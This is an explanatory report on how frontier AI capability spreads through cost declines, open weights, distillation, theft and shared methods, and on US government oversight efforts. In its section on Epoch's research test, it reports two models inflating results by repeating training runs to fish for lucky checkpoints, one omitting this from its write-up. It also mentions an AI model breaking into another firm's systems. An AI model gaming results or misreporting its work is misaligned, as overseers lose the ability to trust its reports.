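Part of the fall may also come from investors' money. One reader of their article pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so the price to customers may be falling faster than the cost of the computation. *The Price of Progress* estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, which it puts at 3-fold a year, it looks only at open-weight models, where competition among many hosts keeps markups low, and divides out the falling price of hardware. It also cites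 earlier studies with results from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. All these estimates show prices falling, but they vary too much for any exact rate to be reliable.

At the same time, the best models have been getting more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. A new superintelligence might at first be too expensive for anyone but its builder to use much, then become cheap within a few years.

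### OpenAI's sudden improvement

The cost of old abilities could keep falling while the leaders pull further ahead. Some evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

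Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 80% gives 0.22. The tester calculates the loss for every token in a sample and takes the average.

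OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, so nine months at the new rate brought as much improvement as five years at the old one. This means the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

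This is surprising, because on an ordinary loss curve each improvement takes more compute than the last. There are several possible explanations.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up with its own plans. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used chips it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. That would be a one-off jump. The older data fit this explanation well, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

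The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its sample was small. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. That change may distort comparisons with the oldest models, but it can't easily explain a break in 2026.

Raschka wanted to see the same results plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from more chips and how much from better methods. The split matters a lot for the cost claim, because rivals without the money can't build a larger cluster but might copy a better method as soon as they learn about it.

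Loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later training in which software rewards a model for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Two developers could therefore have the same loss even though one had a much better model.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also falls over time, but scores from developers with different tokenizers and test texts can't be compared directly. So OpenAI's figures show that OpenAI sped up, but not that its lead over anyone has grown.

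### When AI does the research

A leader might also pull away because its AI helps build the next AI, as in Yudkowsky's "foom" scenario. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the main question as whether this loop would speed up even if the company got no more chips. If so, a lead of a few months could grow into a huge difference in ability.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson found that the effect was larger and growing faster than he had expected. He became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, and moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

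Anthropic's speed-up may have a less dramatic explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited that to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, and he asks why this shouldn't be the same change in training, adopted later. If he is right, the episode is evidence that a major advance spread from one leading developer to another in about a year.

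Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) directly tested whether AI could do research by itself. Two models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet connection, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

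By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for time and excluding gains that broke the rules, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. A human would have to check every result from such a researcher, which would take away much of the time saved.

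Newer models that already knew the human method still didn't fully match it, so they had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. In a separate test in November, Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These tests are good evidence that AI couldn't replace a whole research team in autumn 2026, but weaker evidence of how much it helps one. The invention test covered a single problem with a budget of thousands of dollars, whereas Anthropic spends over $100 million a day on compute and has people to direct its agents. Owen and Bye also describe progress as exceptionally fast.

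If AI learns to do the research, developers will be able to buy research effort by buying chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. A company with a tenth of the compute this would take could run nearly 200 million. A brilliant small team could no longer make up for its lack of hardware with better ideas, because the richest companies would have far more researchers as well as far more chips.

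### Why chips are the easiest input to control

Governments can control chips more easily than methods or weights, partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips designed in the United States. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make most of the fast memory those chips need. A few governments working together could therefore stop most of the supply.

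Large clusters are also difficult to hide. A gigawatt data centre uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, and neighbours can see it being built for about two years. Even without any legal power to inspect sites, Epoch could estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. It also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. These controls seem to have substantially limited China's hardware. Epoch estimates that the Horinger site, which uses Huawei chips, has the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. It expects Huawei's products to improve a lot by 2030, but thinks export controls will hold back the most important ways of scaling them up. Epoch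 also finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

The effect on Chinese AI models is much smaller. In the March 2026 ranking, where people vote for the better of two answers, Anthropic scored 1,503 and DeepSeek 1,424. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. Votes on chatbot answers are a poor test of the hardest abilities, but a gap this small suggests that a shortage of chips slows a competent developer without keeping it from the frontier.

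Smuggling weakens the controls further. Epoch found trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 100,000 chips, similar to the estimated capacity of the Horinger site. The true number may be lower, since complete servers cost more than the chips inside them, and trade statistics are indirect evidence of smuggling.

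About 100,000 H100s wouldn't support a rival to the largest American developers. Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, about twenty times as many, in the third quarter of 2026. But a group that needed only 1,000 chips would need just $30 million worth, and a market that can move $3 billion worth could easily supply them.

Better methods will make such small clusters more important. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 400 of the same chips in five years. An inspector trying to catch everyone training it would then have to look for a few racks in an ordinary building.

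## How capability leaves the organisation that built it

People can get a capability without paying to create it, unlike a small developer that waits for training to get cheaper and then pays for it. They can download a finished model, train their own on its answers, steal its weights, or learn its methods from publications and former employees.

| Route | What the taker gets | What the taker still needs | Evidence |
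|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | The finished model | Chips to run it | Public and well measured |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers | A model to train, chips and engineers | Detailed accusations, partly disputed |
| Theft of weights | The finished model | A way in, then chips to run it | A few confirmed leaks |
| Publications and departing staff | Methods and experience | Chips, data and money for training | Common, but hard to measure |

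### Released weights

Chinese companies, chiefly Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), make the best open-weight models. They pay to train these models and then let anyone download them. So how long everyone else waits for a model as capable as the American leaders' depends on how far the Chinese companies are behind, and on whether they keep releasing their models.

Epoch AI calculated the lag for the first five months of 2026 like this:

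1. For each day, take the open-weight model with the highest score so far on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks.
2. Find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days between the two dates, and average the result over the whole period.

The average lag was four months, but Epoch's test for catching up is generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

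Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows why the choice of test matters. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. Each score is uncertain by several points, so Gemini 3 Pro may not have been better.

A simpler method is to look up when a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, and the best closed model at the time scored 60. The 3.4 months is the age of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, so we can't tell from it when an open model will reach 60.

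Both figures probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, and finds a much longer lag on the private ones. Epoch adds that closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than public tests can show.

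How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the ability being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills with 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks, where the model had to plan a long attack on its own. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks, but only a model almost seven months older on the networks. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two measurements from the autumn, one of them on furniture assembly.

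| Measured by | When | Abilities | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | General, private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
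| Epoch AI | September 2026 | IKEA furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Most people couldn't run these open models at home. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 64 billion weights even when they are compressed to half a byte each. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes at the same compression. A home user has to wait for somebody to train a much smaller model that is equally good.

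In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card reach the same benchmark scores as frontier models a year or less later. That estimate is old by the standards of AI, and it probably understates the lag for long projects, which take a lot of memory and many hours of computation.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what customers do with it, ban some of them, add new safeguards, or switch the model off. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. Pilz and colleagues call this "irreversible proliferation". The company can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but it can't find the copies other people have made or force anyone to delete them.

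Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much either, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models. Those models were also cheap to use. A long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far than the other two.

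In September and October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy of the model, DeepSeek had no way to stop it.

### Chinese models in American companies

The South Korean case comes from a report of 20 November 2026 on how American businesses use Chinese open-weight models, by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their staff investigated for seven months, obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings.

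The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They compare this with American phone companies buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. An AI model is even harder to remove, because engineers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without recording where it came from.

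IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use the models.

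The 12 recommendations include a national programme to build American open-weight models, a record of which models each product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) reported that Chinese industry experts had already called the inquiry politically driven in August and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

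The chairmen have good evidence that companies use the models, because it comes from the companies themselves. Their claim that Beijing is trying to make other countries dependent is harder to check. They support it by quoting researchers at a Chinese state academy, but an ordinary company trying to win customers from a richer rival might also give its product away. Beijing's motive matters less to the oversight claim than the difficulty of tracing the models. Congress needed document requests to learn what a few well-known companies were running, and anyone hiding a model would be much harder to find.

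### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting another 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

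In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) concluded that distillation is the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They also concluded that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba didn't respond when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, asked it to comment on the June accusation. When American officials claimed in July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by copying, independent researchers told Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of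 ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

It seems very likely that large-scale copying took place, since two rival companies and three agencies describe it and the Chinese ministry defends the practice as normal. It is much less clear how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure this.

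If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 20 trillion that a developer might use in basic training. Distillation on this scale therefore can't replace basic training, but it could still help a lot in the later rounds, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools. At $25 per million tokens, a typical price for the output of a leading model, all 16 billion tokens would cost about $400,000, far less than it would cost to discover the same techniques.

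The copier needs access to the stronger model, which its developer can restrict. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that safeguards Anthropic introduced in October stop customers from editing the conversation history in ways that reveal the model's reasoning. A company that never lets outsiders use its superintelligence would prevent this kind of copying completely. Selling access only to selected customers is less secure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one case of illicit distillation involving the company's most capable class of models.

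### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without having to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is the most thorough public study of how to prevent such theft. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security. Level 1 should keep out amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

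Nevo and colleagues concluded that no AI company could yet reach level 5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. In the meantime, they recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and strengthening the software through which staff and customers use the model. These measures slow research, because engineers need the weights for their daily work. A company in a close race may therefore have the same reason to skimp on security as on safety.

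The confirmed leaks of model weights involve older or weaker models. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. Both developers had voluntarily shared the weights before they were leaked.

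Employees have also stolen other secrets. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI.

No developer seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company might not notice a theft, or might keep quiet about it.

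### What published methods and former employees carry

A research paper gives other organisations an idea, and often the code to try it. An employee who changes jobs also brings unwritten knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed and how to keep thousands of chips working together. Neither provides the trained model's weights (unless the employee steals them), so other organisations still have to pay for training.

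In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom identifies the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. He also explains that companies publish because the best young researchers want to show what they can do, and so prefer employers who let them present their work. But copying an idea takes time and effort even when its inventor explains it freely, so the inventor still has a short period of effective monopoly.

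Anthropic shows how much capability employees can take with them when they leave a company. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and its models now compete with OpenAI's for first place. The founders also raised billions of dollars, so the example supports the claim that such models are expensive to build, but it weakens any hope that one company could keep its methods to itself.

A company can hide its methods and still soon lose its lead. OpenAI revealed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published the method in a paper that other developers could read. The American agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1, so keeping the method secret may not have stopped DeepSeek from learning from those models' outputs.

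### Training on scattered machines

People who have no model to copy might pool their computers and train one together over the internet. They could share the cost of the chips and electricity, and no single building would attract an inspector's attention.

The main difficulty is communication. Chips in a data centre constantly exchange the small changes that training makes to the weights, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. The usual solution is for each group of machines to train separately for a while, then compress its changes and share them with the others.

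An early example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect and its volunteers trained on a trillion tokens in 2024. That took 6 × 10²² operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took nearly 5 × 10²³ operations by the same rule.

If a frontier run now takes 3 × 10²⁷ operations, Covenant-72B used about a six-thousandth of that. It is much closer to good open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, only 20 times as many. Scattered training is therefore a long way from producing the first superintelligence, but it could let people reproduce an older capability once better methods have reduced the computation it needs.

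### Is openness good or bad?

Releasing a model gives it to reckless people as well as careful ones, but keeping it secret leaves the power with whoever built it. Bostrom divides the issue into two problems: getting a superintelligence to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

Openness probably makes the first problem harder. If everyone has the same methods, there will be more leaders and they will be closer together. Bostrom imagines a developer that finishes a superintelligence and then needs six more months to make it safe. In a close race, the developer can't wait that long without losing its lead to somebody less careful. The same applies if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Open-weight models now lag the leading models by about six months on several tests, so a leader who paused for that long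 could find that anyone can download an equally capable model.

On the second problem, openness makes it less likely that one company or a small group ends up controlling everything. This was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Elon Musk argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) makes a similar case for Chinese models as a way to keep the American technology giants from gaining such control. China Daily is a state newspaper and hardly neutral, but that doesn't make the worry about concentrated power any less valid.

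Bostrom isn't sure which builders would gain from openness. If everyone knows the methods, the winner may be whoever has the most chips, which favours governments and large companies. But if chips are plentiful and only one insight is missing, openness helps small groups. Suppose one group has 1,000 researchers and another has ten. If a group's chance of finding the last insight is proportional to its size, the large group is 100 times as likely to find it. If research were secret and each group had to discover everything alone, a group's chance of winning might grow with the square of its size, which would make the large group 10,000 times as likely to win.

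Bostrom also doubts that openness would produce many AIs that keep each other in check, since AIs built from one open design may share its flaws. He prefers partial openness, in which developers publish their safety techniques and goals and let outsiders help supervise them, but don't necessarily publish everything that makes their systems more capable.

Bostrom wrote mainly about openly published methods and code. Releasing weights gives the recipient more, because it spares them the expense of training as well as that of discovery. Open weights also have practical benefits that have little to do with who wins a race. AISI points out that a hospital or a bank can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, that the developer can't change or withdraw an open model that a business relies on, and that some safety research requires direct access to the weights.

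Open models can help with defence too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke into its systems in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the system that stopped one attack can stop millions more. It also reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as criminal gangs can.

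The case for openness is strong for today's models, because the benefits are large and many of the harms are limited. It is much weaker for a model that could escape human control or help someone kill millions of people. A developer can't take back a model once it's released, so it makes sense to delay release until the dangers are reasonably well understood.

### How long the first builder has it to itself

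In 2026, a capability that a leading company sold to the public typically reached open-weight models four to ten months later. For hard or unfamiliar work, the lag was probably closer to ten months. Judging by the 2025 measurement, it took up to a year before a comparable model could run on a gaming graphics card. The first builder also has the capability to itself while it tests the model before release, and possibly for much longer if it decides not to release it.

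The recent trend isn't clear. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The House chairmen argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months earlier. The following month, Epoch measured a lag of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3. Both figures suggest that holding back a dangerous model delays the spread of its capabilities by less than a year.

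The lag could shrink if followers improve at distillation, or if better training methods let them use fewer chips. A single theft could reduce it to days. Defenders might also lose time even if the lag stayed the same. If progress at the frontier became three times as fast, an open model six months behind would lack what now takes 18 months to develop.

The lag could also grow, because it depends on a few companies that don't have to keep releasing their models' weights. Meta, which used to release its Llama models, offers Muse Spark only through its own servers, and Alibaba does the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and that new licences make some large users negotiate separate agreements. It also cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. American developers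 can hide more of their models' reasoning and keep their strongest systems private, and export controls limit how many chips their Chinese rivals can buy. If the Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, most people would have to wait until they could afford to train a model themselves, but anyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it.

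## What governments have overseen so far

The oversight claim holds only if governments have real power over everyone who could build a superintelligence. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would go further and take charge of the work itself, with some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### The forecast of a state project

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argues that once officials understand this, they will not leave the work to a start-up, which he compares to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

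He also thinks a private company couldn't do the job. He expects that Chinese spies would steal the weights, and that only a government could provide the vetting, monitoring and guarded data centres to stop them. The RAND study of weight theft similarly concluded that companies would need help from national security agencies. He also argues that a private project would leave one chief executive in command of something like a nuclear arsenal. Competing companies would struggle to slow down for safety, he says, while a single merged project could decide to spend three months of its lead on more tests.

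Aschenbrenner expects the project to look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than literal nationalisation. It might be a joint venture in which the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. On the five levels of oversight, this would amount to state ownership in practice.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Manhattan Project, which started slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, the government formed a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money (about $135,000 today). In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner saw the same pattern in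 early 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid until Congress suddenly appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

This makes the forecast hard to test before the end of 2028, because a government that is about to act looks much like one that never will. But Aschenbrenner did say what would prompt the government to act, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, and he expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. In 2026, AI models did break into other organisations' systems. The government gave its intelligence agencies a larger role, and officials reportedly discussed buying stakes in AI companies, which fits his forecast. However, the government has not merged any laboratories or taken command of one.

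Critics reply that states usually buy strategic technologies. Armies depend on electricity, steel, computers and the internet, and no government needed a Manhattan Project to get them. A state can leave most of the supply chain open and guard the last few steps. A rival with plenty of electricity and good engineers still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints. If AI is a general-purpose input like electricity, the government can buy it from private companies and protect only the data and tools that turn it into a weapon. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls so much of the process, from raw material to finished bomb.

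This is a good argument about today's AI, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. Someone who stole the weights of a superintelligence might not need the blueprints, because the model could work out the last steps itself. Training would then be the hardest step to copy, and a government that wanted to stay ahead would have to guard the finished model. The United States already restricts the export of the chips used in training, which suggests officials partly accept this reasoning.

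A government could also want control but be too late to get it. If the first AI that alarms officials can already do AI research, other groups may have similar AIs within a year. Officials would have more time if an AI that can do most office jobs arrived several years before one that can do AI research, and if training the research AI still took a giant data centre.

### A voluntary test and a voluntary accord

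Donald Trump's main attempt to oversee AI models before release is an executive order he signed on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May, but Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he delayed it, apparently after calls from technology executives and his former AI adviser, David Sacks. The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump settled on a limit of 30 days.

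The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
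4. The developer and the government choose partners who get the model early, so that they can use it to protect things like power grids and hospitals.

Developers can refuse to take part, and the order explicitly rules out using this process as a basis for mandatory licences. The process also covers only hacking, so officials wouldn't have to examine a model that was bad at breaking into computers but good at deceiving its builders or designing a biological virus.

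*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before the order was signed. The order therefore made an existing practice more formal.

Outsiders can't tell how much the White House's framework for testing AI models has added. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the rules, who had seen them, or when companies would start using them. The rules were still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By 6 October, two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the rules (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret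 AI framework*). Officials have a decent reason to keep a hacking test secret, since publishing it might help attackers or let developers train for it. It is much harder to see why they would withhold the names of companies that have agreed to take it.

The accord of 29 September is more public but also voluntary. The Associated Press lists the signers as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) counts "four layers of controls and auditing". Three are the internal controls, the outside auditor and the board committee. The fourth is apparently an internal audit, since the committee would also read reports from internal auditors.

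The accord has no legal force and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Each company's reports go to its own board, so officials may learn nothing unless the company tells them. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". A committee without legal powers would depend on the companies' cooperation. Some signers were already meeting some of the commitments in the accord or had promised to.

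Even people who signed or supported the text disagreed about what it meant. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The text allows both readings because it states that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. An audit rule with penalties would be a real improvement, since an auditor could report that a company had ignored its own controls and somebody could then punish the company. But Trump promised that same day never to stifle AI's growth, which made such a rule sound unlikely.

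### What the consumer regulator can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, can investigate AI companies without waiting for a new law. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from executives.

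The agency is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which puts the inquiry at the lowest of the five levels of oversight. But its investigators can compel answers, which neither the June order nor the accord allows. They might also be able to enforce parts of the accord, because a company that publicly promises an outside audit and never holds one could be deceiving its customers.

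The FTC can impose severe remedies. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about facial recognition, delete the algorithms it had built from their photos. In principle, the FTC could seek a similar order against a frontier developer. But such cases take months or years, and deleting the developer's copy of a model achieves little if someone else already has the weights.

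### The bills that would go further

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a bill for mandatory review on the day of the accord. Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. Cruz objected, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

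Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. The terms that Roll Call lists don't include an outright power to refuse a release.

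Cruz objected that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for independent judges, wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily in a race with China. But his party is not united on this. In an op-ed published the same day, Republican senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before release.

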